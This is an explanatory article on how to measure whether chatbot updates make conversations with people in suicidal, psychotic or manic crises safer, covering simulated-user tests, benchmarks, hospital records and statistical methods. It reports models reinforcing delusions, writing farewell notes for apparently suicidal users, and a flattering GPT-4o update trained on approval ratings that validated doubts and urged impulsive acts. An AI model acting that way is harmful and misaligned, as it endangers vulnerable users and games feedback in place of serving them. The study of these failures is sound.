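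### One cast of simulated users for 77 models

Transluce published a much larger comparison on 31 August 2026. It covered 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Transluce built 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them meant as difficult edge cases. The simulated users held more than 50,000 conversations with the models, averaging about 20 messages each.

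Automated judges checked the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of these, such as encouraging suicide, have a well understood effect on people in crisis. The effects of the other seven, which Transluce came across during the work, are less clear. Human labelling was one check on the judges and the simulated users.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of the relevant conversations, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models connected users to human support more often than the older ones did.

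Sampling error can't explain a gap of that size. In the least favourable pair, the old model is at 69 percent and the new one at 36. Even if only 50 of the simulated users were relevant and repeat conversations with the same user added no information, the difference would be 33 points, with a margin of error of about 18 points. Grading is also unlikely to explain the gap, because the same judges applied the same definitions to old and new models. The judges could still be biased toward the phrasing of newer models, but the bias would have to be very large to produce this gap.

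Newer models are safer as a broad trend, but the range from 2 to 36 percent matters as much as the drop, because switching from one recent model to another could easily leave a user with the less safe of the two. These percentages do not estimate how often chatbots reinforce real users' delusions, because Transluce deliberately made many of its simulated users hard to handle.

Most of the remaining failures begin when a user whose messages suggest that they are suicidal asks for help with a task, such as writing a short story about a suicide or farewell notes to relatives, and the model treats it as an ordinary writing job. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study* (2026). Models increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour in the same answer. They might urge the user to seek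 support and then write the farewell note anyway. Older models were more likely to write it with no sign of concern.

When a newer model adds words of concern but still writes the note the user asked for, whether its answer is safer depends on what the user does with it. The answer is safer if the concern leads them to call a friend, but about as dangerous as the old one if they skip to the note. Transluce scored the two behaviours separately. A test that gives credit for any mention of a crisis line would record a clear improvement in both cases.

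OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models Transluce was testing, scanned their users' chats over a set period and, as Axios describes it, sent Transluce anonymised patterns rather than the conversations themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users behave more like real ones. This is a sensible way to make a test more realistic while keeping messages private, but it also carries over any gaps in the companies' scans. If their software overlooks people whose distress is subtle, those people are probably missing from the patterns too.

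The companies' involvement calls for some caution, especially because the main result is good news for them. OpenAI told Axios that it "shows encouraging progress". But Transluce has disclosed far more than usual. It published a template of the legal agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a statement of the conditions under which it worked. It also released the transcripts and more than a million judging results, so a sceptic can grade the conversations again with different rules.

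### The developer interface and the app

The agreements also let Transluce compare the consumer apps with the developer interface, or API, which gives fairly direct access to a model. The ChatGPT and Claude apps add each company's hidden instructions and any safeguards it has built. OpenAI objected to the Center's test because of this difference, since a harmful answer through the API might never have reached someone using the app.

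For the models it could test through both the app and the API, Transluce found that the app was not generally safer, apart from showing banners that point to sources of help. The objection that a test used the API instead of the app is therefore weaker than it was in 2025, at least without evidence about the particular model. This finding doesn't fully answer OpenAI's objection to the Center's test, because GPT-4o and others of its generation were no longer in the apps when Transluce ran its evaluation, so it could test them only through the API. Nobody outside OpenAI can now find out how ChatGPT with GPT-4o would have treated these simulated users.

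Outside testers will keep losing access to the old models they need for comparisons, because companies withdraw them, sometimes within months. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) were still working on *DistressBench*, a benchmark of conversations about suicide and self-harm, when three of their 25 models became unavailable on the service they were using. They still had the old answers but couldn't ask those models new questions.

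Their results also include a version comparison whose outcome depends on how the interface handles empty answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6 percent and its predecessor, Fable 5, scored 69.4. Empty final answers scored zero, and Fable 5 returned them in 7.5 percent of attempts, against 1.7 percent for Fable 5.1. In the 668 conversations where both versions replied, the newer one scored 72.6 percent and the older one 74.9. The update made the model answer more often, but its answers were slightly worse.

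The blank responses came from a filter between the model and the testers, but Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether it belonged to Anthropic or to the service connecting them. Oddly, Fable 5 returned nothing in 34 percent of attempts at conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about planning a suicide.

Both comparisons are legitimate. People who use the model through the API receive the blank responses too, so the newer version is better for them overall. But Rein and colleagues note that the consumer app may not have the same filter. If it doesn't, app users could have had the slightly worse answers without the benefit of fewer blanks, and a test of the API alone would wrongly suggest that the update had helped them.

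Testing through the API can also miss safeguards that work across several conversations, such as ChatGPT's safety summaries. If each test conversation starts with no history, these safeguards have no earlier information to use.

### Harmless answers and complete ones

For *DistressBench*, clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, each with at most five user messages and usually no more than three. For each conversation, they also revised a language model's draft list of what a good final answer should contain. Three AI judges checked the answers against these lists, which contain 6,901 criteria in all. The best of the 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4 percent of the criteria by weight, and the median model met 71.4 percent.

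The median model passed 94.5 percent of the criteria on harmless content and 98.2 percent of those on not moralising, but only 46 percent of those on calming the situation. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still left out at least one source of help or safety step that the clinicians had asked for.

That last figure is mostly consistent with Transluce's finding that recent models were much more likely to connect people with human support. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations that fell short and found that 94.5 percent still offered some route to human help. If the same share holds across the 35.3 percent, the model suggested nobody to turn to in roughly 2 percent of recognised crises. Nearly all the models would therefore pass a test that accepted any referral, but they would fail about a third of the time if the test required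 the right one.

The same difference in standards probably explains some of the disagreement among other recent tests. *K-Bench* (2026) ran conversations of up to 20 turns in which risks such as suicidality or domestic violence emerged gradually, and concluded that current models can perform "remarkably well". It had checked its simulated patients against real chats with AI, so the finding deserves some weight. The company Mpathic had its clinicians play users in longer conversations, and found few dangerous answers but many missed cues when distress was subtle. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) points out that the leading AI companies pay Mpathic to improve their models, which gives it a reason to find problems it could help fix, but also a reason not to upset its customers.

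The tests give mostly consistent results on flagrant harm. Current models seldom encourage suicide outright, and they do well when a user states the danger plainly. Results differ for conversations where the danger is implicit, and the tests set different standards for how much a good answer must do beyond avoiding harm.

An answer's length can also affect its score. In *DistressBench*, longer answers met more criteria, even among repeated answers from the same model to the same user. Muse Spark 1.2's median answer was 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and a statistical adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may penalize long answers too much, since a safety plan takes space. But an update that only made a chatbot wordier would probably raise its score, even though someone in acute distress may not read such a long answer.

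It is also unclear whether clinicians would prefer the higher-scoring answers. They agreed with one another reasonably well on whether an answer met a particular criterion, but barely more often than chance on whether they would send it to the user. Rein and colleagues therefore treat the score as a count of criteria met, not as a measure of care.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), published on 23 September, presents an open benchmark that outsiders can use, built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It covers emergencies as well as everyday stress, difficult relationships and people who are supporting someone else. A machine-written news brief, DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), reports that it has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria.

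The wider scope is useful because an update that handles emergencies better could still give worse answers to people who are merely lonely or worried. The benchmark is open, so anyone can run two versions of a model through it and check the result. But a developer can train on an open test, deliberately or by accident, and a higher score might then reflect familiarity with the questions. Rein and colleagues hold back half of their conversations for this reason. It would help an outsider using MentalHealthBench to judge OpenAI's next update to write some new conversations of the same kind.

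### How much a clean result can prove

As models improve, testers will more often find no harmful answers at all. Suppose a new version gets through $n$ independent test conversations without one. If its true rate of harmful answers is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

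$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test finds no harm in 300 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 conversations, the upper limit falls to about 1 in 1,000.

Transluce's 50,000 conversations come to about 650 for each of the 77 variants, if they were evenly spread. A variant that never encouraged suicide in 650 conversations could still do so in up to 0.46 percent of similar ones, assuming the 650 were independent trials. But there were only 157 simulated users, so each variant had about four conversations with each user. If those four always went the same way, there would be only 157 independent trials and the limit would rise to 1.9 percent.

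Even a low failure rate can affect many people. OpenAI's 2025 estimate implied that about 1.2 million users a week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At a failure rate of 0.46 percent, about 5,500 of them would get a harmful answer each week. The real rate may be far lower, but 650 conversations without a failure can't show that it is.

It is harder still to show that an update made a rare failure rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through a case with 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark called AdvBench. Suppose the old version gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, and the company says that the new one does so once in 2,000. If the company is right, the chance of a clean result is $0.9995^{520}$, or 77 percent. If nothing has changed, it is $0.999^{520}$, or 59 percent. The ratio between these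 is

$$\frac{0.999^{520}}{0.9995^{520}} \approx 0.77$$

where 1 would mean that the result carried no information. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should afterwards put the odds of an improvement at about 56 percent. To make a clean result 20 times likelier under the lower rate than under the higher one would take about 6,000 prompts. For a failure that an update had supposedly cut from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000, it would take about 600,000.

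Transluce's results show that such tests can still detect common failures, and Kaur does not dismiss them. If a model reinforces delusions 69 percent of the time, the chance that it gets through five independent conversations without doing so is about 0.3 percent. A few hundred conversations are plenty to detect failures that common. Failures that are rare even in the test are harder to detect, and they make up more of what remains as vendors fix the common ones.

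Harder tests help more than longer ones. Kaur imagines a procedure that draws a harmful answer from an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and from a safe one 10 percent of the time. In the case of the halved rate, one trial without a harmful answer gives about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts. This is a good argument for testing with deliberately difficult simulated users. But the more a tester selects for difficulty, the less the failure rate resembles the rate in ordinary use.

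A simulation can put the same user, in the same crisis, in front of both versions, which never happens in real use. If the newer model behaves better under those conditions, with the same judge, the model is very probably the reason, and Transluce's results are good evidence of that kind. But in Keeman and Keeman's scripts and in *DistressBench*, the user's next message is the same whatever the chatbot writes. Transluce's simulated users can react, but they can't go to hospital or call a sister. To estimate injuries from these tests, researchers would need to know how many real people have such conversations with each version, and how often a bad answer leads to harm. Rein and colleagues don't claim that their scores track real-world harm, and a vendor that cites such scores for an update has no better basis for claiming that they do.

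## Hospital records of chatbot-related psychosis before and after GPT-4o

Unlike tests with simulated users, hospital records can show harm to real people, and they sometimes mention a patient's chatbot use. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville noticed more patients arriving with delusions that involved AI and went back through the records to count them, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

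In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between 1 December 2022 and 15 April 2026. They searched the notes for words related to AI, kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes to discard chance matches, which left 73 patients. In 28 of them, chatbot use had apparently made the psychosis worse, which Bergson and colleagues call AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes.

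Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (60.7 percent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 harmless users and 8 of the 28 with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. That's plausible, but doctors also tend to take the fullest history from new patients, so they may be more likely to hear about a chatbot during a first episode.

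Of the 28 cases, 24 (85.7 percent) entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The abstract of an earlier version, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, pointed to "the more sycophantic GPT-4o", meaning it was more inclined to flatter and agree. The published article is more careful, noting that the high number of cases coincides with the model's documented sycophancy but that the study's design cannot establish causation.

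The increase from four cases before GPT-4o to 24 after does not by itself measure the harm GPT-4o did. For the same reason, a drop in cases after GPT-5 replaced it would not by itself show that the update had worked.

### How many cases to expect if GPT-4o made no difference

GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024, so about 57 percent of the study window falls after its release. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the release, compared with the 16 expected at a constant rate. The chance of getting 24 or more at that rate is about 1 in 800, so the rate of recorded cases almost certainly rose. It went from about one every four months to about one a month, or 4.5 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 18.

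But far more people were using chatbots by then. Suppose ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users throughout the 17 months before GPT-4o. Joining up the company's later figures with straight lines gives an average of about 550 million over the 23 months after it. If each user's risk never changed, the number of cases after the release would be

$$28 \times \frac{23 \times 550}{23 \times 550 + 17 \times 100} \approx 25$$

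That is one more than the hospital recorded. The estimate is rough, because it applies worldwide figures to a hospital in Tennessee, and the notes mentioned ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases. Still, growth in use could account for the whole increase.

These records don't show that GPT-4o was safe. With only four cases before the release, the risk per user afterwards could have been less than a third of what it was before or more than three times as high. Transluce's simulations, in which GPT-4o reinforced delusions far more often than newer models did, are much better evidence against it than the hospital records.

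The release date is also an odd place to divide the cases. Bergson and colleagues cite a statement OpenAI made in April 2025 as evidence of GPT-4o's sycophancy. The statement followed an update that month, nearly a year after the release, that had made the model more flattering. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, so more than a third of the period "after GPT-4o" falls after that change. A patient in the later group could have used the original GPT-4o, the more flattering version, GPT-5 or another company's chatbot. Monthly counts would help to separate these periods, but the article doesn't give any.

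The 28 patients are 0.013 percent of everyone who received mental health care over 40 months. Bergson and colleagues say this converges with OpenAI's estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users and 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But patients, weekly users and messages are different units, so it is probably a coincidence that 0.013 and 0.01 percent are close.

### When doctors start asking

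Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard found a similar rise in the Central Denmark Region and doubted that all of it was real. They screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients there from September 2022 to June 2025. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, they searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients.

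After reading these notes, the researchers judged that chatbots had potentially harmed 38 of the patients. Delusions had worsened in 11 cases. In six, the chatbot seemed to have worsened suicidal thoughts or the patient had asked it about methods of self-injury. In five, the patient had used it to fixate on calories, which worsened an eating disorder. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

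Østergaard, who led the study, concludes in Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The researchers stress that the notes don't prove chatbots caused the harm, because the patients might have got worse anyway. Notes describing apparent harm became clearly more common over the study period, and Østergaard thinks this was partly because staff became more aware of chatbots. But Østergaard also thinks the 38 cases are only a small fraction of the total, since staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots and many patients presumably never mentioned them.

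If most cases go unrecorded, the recorded number can change a lot while the true number stays the same. Suppose chatbots worsen psychosis in 20 of a hospital's patients each year. If staff notice one in ten, the records show 2 cases, and if they later notice half, the records show 10. An update then halves the true number to 10, but staff now notice nine in ten, so the records show 9. The update appears to have had almost no effect, though it prevented harm to ten patients a year. Conversely, if the update does nothing but staff lose interest and go from noticing half of the 20 cases to noticing a quarter, recorded cases fall from 10 to 5.

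This kind of attention seems to have changed quickly. Dolan (2025) reports in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that monthly views of a 2023 editorial by Østergaard, which had warned of chatbot-induced delusions, rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, as news coverage surged. One psychiatrist quoted in the University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* had never treated a patient whose psychosis a chatbot had triggered, but had heard of such cases and started asking patients about their chatbot use. In January 2026, during the last months of the Vanderbilt study, *The New York Times* published accounts from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, 2026). Vanderbilt's clinicians had noticed a rise before they began counting, so some of them were probably already asking patients about chatbot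 use.

Research has the same effect as news. Bergson and colleagues recommend that psychiatrists routinely ask about AI use. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) recommend the same in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, and *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* gives clinicians a structure for asking. Routine questions are good for patients, but they will increase recorded cases regardless of what happens to the models.

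Counting news stories would be worse than counting hospital records. Chung, Bernier and Hudon found 71 articles that described only 36 separate cases (*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*). More than half of the reports with complete data on severity concerned suicides, and only 1 in 61 drew on police or medical documents. An interviewee in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) warns that reports may also leave out medical context, such as a family history of schizophrenia.

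Search terms can also distort a comparison. The Danish search would miss notes that mention only Claude or Gemini, so it wouldn't count users who switched to one of those after an update and then fell ill. Some doctors probably also write "ChatGPT" when they mean any chatbot, which would attribute cases involving other companies' products to OpenAI.

The notes about harmless use offer a partial check on whether doctors are just asking about chatbots more often. If they are, recorded recipe searches should rise along with recorded delusions. A rise in delusions alone would be more worrying. Bergson and colleagues found 17 patients whose use was harmless, but they give separate counts for before and after GPT-4o only for the patients with AI psychosis, so the check can't be done with their figures. It would also fail if doctors who had read about AI psychosis asked about chatbots only when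 a patient seemed deluded.

### Following the trend

With enough regular measurements, researchers can use an *interrupted time series*. They take the same count every month, say, and test whether it changed course when the update arrived. According to *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies*, a major strength of this design is that it can separate the effect of an intervention from change that would have happened anyway. The usual model is

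$$Y = b_0 + b_1 \cdot \text{time} + b_2 \cdot \text{after} + b_3 \cdot \text{time since update} + \text{error}$$

Here $Y$ is the number of cases in a month, $b_0$ is the level at the start and $b_1$ is the monthly trend before the update. The variable "after" is 0 before the update and 1 from then on, so $b_2$ is any sudden jump or drop at the update. "Time since update" counts the months from the update and is 0 before it, so $b_3$ is the change in the trend, and the new trend is $b_1 + b_3$. The error term is the variation that the rest of the model doesn't explain. *Internet of things in healthcare for patient safety* uses the same form to study falls among patients.

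Suppose a group of hospitals starts at 10 cases a month and the number grows by half a case each month. After a year, a company releases an update that immediately prevents 3 cases a month, plus another quarter of a case for each month that passes. So $b_0 = 10$, $b_1 = 0.5$, $b_2 = -3$ and $b_3 = -0.25$. At month 18, six months after the update, the hospitals have 14.5 cases instead of the 19 they would have had without it.

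The time series shows that the update prevented about 52 cases over the second year, when the average was about 14.4 cases a month and would have been 18.75 without the update. A simple pre-post comparison would wrongly suggest that the update did harm, because the average in the first year was 12.75.

The method needs enough months of data before and after the update. Drawing the trend lines takes at least two measurements on each side, as *The performance of interrupted time series designs* explains, but in practice researchers want more. *Evaluating the impact of the National Health Insurance Fund oncology benefits package*, a study of cancer care in Nairobi, cites one rule requiring three points on each side and another requiring 50 in total. *Exogenous shocks and citizens’ satisfaction with governmental policies* cites a minimum of eight on each side.

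These rules disagree because the right number depends on the data. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, found that only large effects can be detected when the series is short, when the intervention comes early or late in it, or when neighbouring months resemble each other more closely. All three conditions are likely with chatbots. People want a verdict on an update soon after its release, when it sits near the end of the series. A news story that prompts doctors to ask about chatbots in June will probably still have them asking in July.

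The number of cases matters as much as the number of months. The table gives rough calculations of how many cases a study would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall, assuming equal periods before and after and the usual 5 percent significance level.

| True fall in cases | If the rate is otherwise flat | If the model also has to estimate trends |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 before, 23 after | about 180 before, 90 after |
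| 20% | about 350 before, 280 after | about 1,400 before, 1,100 after |

At Vanderbilt's pace of one case a month, it would take 15 years to collect 180 cases. Fifty similar hospital systems could collect that many in under four months, using weekly counts to get enough data points. A single hospital that found no change after an update would have learned very little. *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research* warns that a non-significant result from too small a study doesn't show that there was no effect.

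Updates also come too quickly for this. Only eight weeks separated ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5 from the October 2025 update, and GPT-5.1 followed in November. The statistical model can include extra terms for each update, but monthly counts would give only one or two data points between updates. According to the Nairobi study, the method is also valid only if nothing else that affects the outcome changed at the same time. OpenAI announced the October update along with an estimate of how many users might be psychotic or manic, which made headlines and may have prompted more doctors to ask about chatbot use.

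In 18 of Vanderbilt's 28 cases, the raters thought the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms. They thought it had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. If this is typical, a better chatbot might make many episodes shorter or milder without preventing them. The number of patients would then hardly change, so researchers would also need a measure such as days in hospital.

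### Updates that follow a bad month

Companies tend to act when things look worst. In the months before OpenAI's October 2025 update, newspapers and magazines ran many alarming stories. Dolan recounts one about Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who spent up to 16 hours a day talking to ChatGPT, which allegedly told Torres to stop taking medication. An update released at such a time will often seem to work even if it does nothing.

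This happens because an unusually bad month is usually bad partly by chance, and the next month probably won't be as bad. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. If a group of hospitals averages four cases a month and the cases are independent, about one month in 20 will have eight or more. Those bad months average 8.7 cases, while the months after them average four. A company that released a useless update after every such month would see cases fall by more than half on average.

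An interrupted time series can make the mistake bigger. Suppose the hospitals have four cases in each of 11 months and nine in the twelfth. The company then releases its useless update, and the hospitals go back to four cases a month for a year. A pre-post comparison of the two years shows a fall of 9 percent. But the spike at the end of the first year tilts the fitted line upwards, so it predicts an average of 6.7 cases a month for the second. Against that line, the update seems to have prevented 33 cases, a fall of 40 percent. The margin of error would be wide, but the company might leave it out of a press release.

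Starting the series years earlier makes a single spike matter less. An analyst can also repeat the calculation without the last few months before the update and check whether the effect is still there. A comparison group helps if it had the same spike and didn't get the update.

Some spikes aren't due to chance. If the flattering version of GPT-4o made more people ill in the spring of 2025, a fall in cases after OpenAI withdrew it would be a real benefit. But OpenAI would mostly be undoing its own mistake, and the fall wouldn't show that the product was safer than it had been in 2024.

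### A patient who relapsed while using the newer model

We can't learn much about GPT-5 from counts of this size. One patient's case offers more detail, because she used both models and her doctors read her chat logs. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, treated in California, who had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder but no previous psychosis. She began using GPT-4o after going 36 hours without sleep while on call. During another sleepless night, she tried to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

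The chatbot warned her that it could never replace her brother, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him. The delusions cleared with an antipsychotic, and she went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her antidepressant and stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, which had automatically moved her to GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after sleeping little because of air travel, she again came to believe she was in touch with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent another three days in hospital.

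Her relapse resembles what drug safety specialists call a *rechallenge*, in which a patient reacts badly to a medicine, stops it, recovers and then takes it again. If the reaction returns, there is much stronger evidence that the medicine caused it. But this test works best when nothing else changes in between. This patient had stopped an antipsychotic, restarted a stimulant and lost sleep, and any of these could have contributed to a relapse even without a chatbot. She also went back to a different version of the product.

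The case does show that someone can relapse while using a model she finds more resistant. That would refute a claim that GPT-5 had removed the risk, but it can't show whether GPT-5 reduced it. If GPT-5 had cut the chance of relapse among patients like her from 60 to 30 percent, three in ten would still have relapsed, and their case reports might read just like this one. The shorter second stay also doesn't show that GPT-5 made the episode milder, since by then her doctors knew which drug worked.

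It's also hard to tell whether symptoms or heavy chatbot use came first. Olisaeloka and colleagues point out that unrecognised symptoms may drive people to use chatbots heavily, which then makes the symptoms worse. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a study that members of the same team planned with Stanford University to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records. Dated logs could show whether a patient's odd beliefs came before the long conversations, and which version of the model the patient was using at the time.

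## The replacement and withdrawal of GPT-4o: who used which model

OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times, withdrew it, brought it back for some users and then withdrew it again, so it is hard to tell which model a ChatGPT user had while GPT-4o was available.

| Date | Change in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 24–25 April 2025 | An update makes GPT-4o noticeably more flattering |
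| 27–29 April 2025 | OpenAI tones it down with new hidden instructions, then restores the earlier version |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default and GPT-4o disappears for most users; paying users get it back within days |
| September 2025 | OpenAI says ChatGPT may move sensitive conversations to another model, whichever one the user picked |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
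| 3 April 2026 | Business, enterprise and education customers lose it in custom chatbots too |

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts 641 days from GPT-4o's release to its retirement, with GPT-4o as the default for the first 451. OpenAI changed the model during that time, making five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in the first year.

### An update that users liked

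OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the flattering version passed the company's checks. That version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Yet OpenAI's offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's pre-release checks covered answers about suicide and health, but none tracked sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and released the version, which it later called the wrong decision.

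An A/B test is a good design if the company assigns people at random, because the two groups then differ only by chance. But the test shows only how an update affects the outcomes the company measures. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. OpenAI had also just begun training the model on those ratings, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The model was therefore trained partly to win the kind of approval that the tests measured, and it did win that approval. The April episode is a good reason to discount user satisfaction when a vendor offers it as evidence that an update is safer.

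Those few days in April offer a cleaner comparison than anything later. GPT-4o was the default, so most people got and then lost the flattering version without choosing to. The change affected hundreds of millions of users.

But the flattering version lasted only about four days. Suppose a country's hospitals normally admit one person a day with chatbot-related psychosis. They would expect four admissions in four days, or eight if the flattering version doubled the rate. Even if the rate stayed the same, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of eight or more admissions. Some people might also have been admitted weeks later, after OpenAI had restored the earlier version.

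### Who kept GPT-4o

From August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted GPT-4o had to pay for it and choose it over the default. OpenAI (2026) says some subscribers needed more time to adapt uses such as creative work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Comparing GPT-4o and GPT-5 users in November 2025 would therefore mean comparing people who wanted a warm chatbot enough to pay for it with nearly everyone else.

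If GPT-4o users turned out to be lonelier, the model might have made them lonelier, or lonely people might have been more eager to keep using it. The bias could also make the model look less harmful than it is, because people who can afford a subscription are probably richer, and richer people tend to be healthier.

By January 2026, according to OpenAI, 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Most users couldn't choose it, because it was available only to those who paid. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the option. Roughly 900 million people used ChatGPT each week that winter, and 0.1 percent of them is 900,000, though the daily number would be lower.

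The mix of people using a model also changes over time. Suppose GPT-4o starts with 1,000 vulnerable users, and every month 5 percent of those remaining have a psychotic episode and stop using it. There are 50 episodes in the first month. By the sixteenth month, only 463 of these users are left and there are 23 episodes, although the model is no safer. Drug safety researchers call this *depletion of susceptibles*. If many vulnerable people have recently started using GPT-5, its users could have more episodes per person than GPT-4o's, even if GPT-5 is the safer model.

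Some people who fell ill while using GPT-4o later used GPT-5. The patient in California who relapsed after ChatGPT moved her to GPT-5 would count as a GPT-5 case. But she had recently had a psychotic episode when she started using that model, and someone new to chatbots usually would not have had one.

Users may not always talk to the model they selected. Wu reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September 2025 that the system could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation. Suppose GPT-4o reinforces delusions in 10 percent of such conversations and the other model does so in 4 percent. If ChatGPT moves half of the GPT-4o users' sensitive conversations to the other model, their rate falls to 7 percent. The gap between users who selected GPT-4o and those who selected the other model then shrinks from 6 points to 3, so the models look more alike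 than they are. To correct for this, a researcher would need to know which model wrote each answer, not just which one the user picked.

People who wanted GPT-4o but couldn't get it would be a more useful comparison group. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reproduces a post from someone who had lost a companion called Solace and was "stuck on a teams account" without GPT-4o. Comparing such people with equally attached subscribers who got the model back would remove much of the difference in attachment. Some other differences would remain, since people with team accounts probably use ChatGPT more for work.

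### Comparing changes instead of levels

*Difference-in-differences* deals with part of the selection problem by comparing how much each group changed. Suppose researchers ask ChatGPT users to rate their distress from 0 to 10 in July 2025 and again in November. One group moves to GPT-5 in August and stays there, while the other goes back to GPT-4o as soon as it can.

| Average distress | July | November | Change |
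|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to GPT-5 | 8.0 | 7.0 | −1.0 |
| Kept GPT-4o | 8.5 | 7.8 | −0.7 |

$$(7.0 - 8.0) - (7.8 - 8.5) = -1.0 - (-0.7) = -0.3$$

Distress fell by 1.0 among people who switched, but it also fell by 0.7 among people who kept the old model, so the estimated effect of switching is −0.3. A pre-post comparison of only the people who switched would overstate the effect as −1.0. Comparing the two groups in November alone would also overstate it, as −0.8, because 0.5 of that gap already existed in July.

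The method cancels out any constant difference between the groups, such as one group having always been lonelier. It relies on the *parallel-trends assumption* that, without the switch, average distress would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Researchers can't observe whether this is true, but they can check whether distress in the two groups moved together in earlier months. If it did, the assumption is more plausible but still not certain.

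The assumption could easily fail if the first survey took place on 9 August instead of in July. People who loved GPT-4o would have just lost it, raising their distress from 8.1 to 8.5, while everyone else would hardly have noticed the change. After GPT-4o returned, the recovery of those who had missed it would account for 0.4 of their later 0.7 fall in distress, leaving an underlying trend of only −0.3. The true effect of switching would then be −0.7, but the method would still report −0.3 and understate the benefit.

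Comparing the two groups could also overstate the benefit of the switch. If the people who kept GPT-4o were becoming more isolated for other reasons, their distress would have fallen less than other people's whichever model they used, and the difference would look like an effect of the switch. By November, OpenAI had also updated GPT-5, and ChatGPT was moving some of the GPT-4o group's most sensitive conversations to other models, so the comparison would no longer be simply between August's GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

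The February 2026 retirement of GPT-4o poses a different problem because OpenAI announced it on 29 January, about two weeks ahead. Wu found that protest posts increased rapidly after the announcement, so a survey in early February would have reached users attached to the model when they were already upset. If they then calmed down, losing GPT-4o would seem to have helped them.

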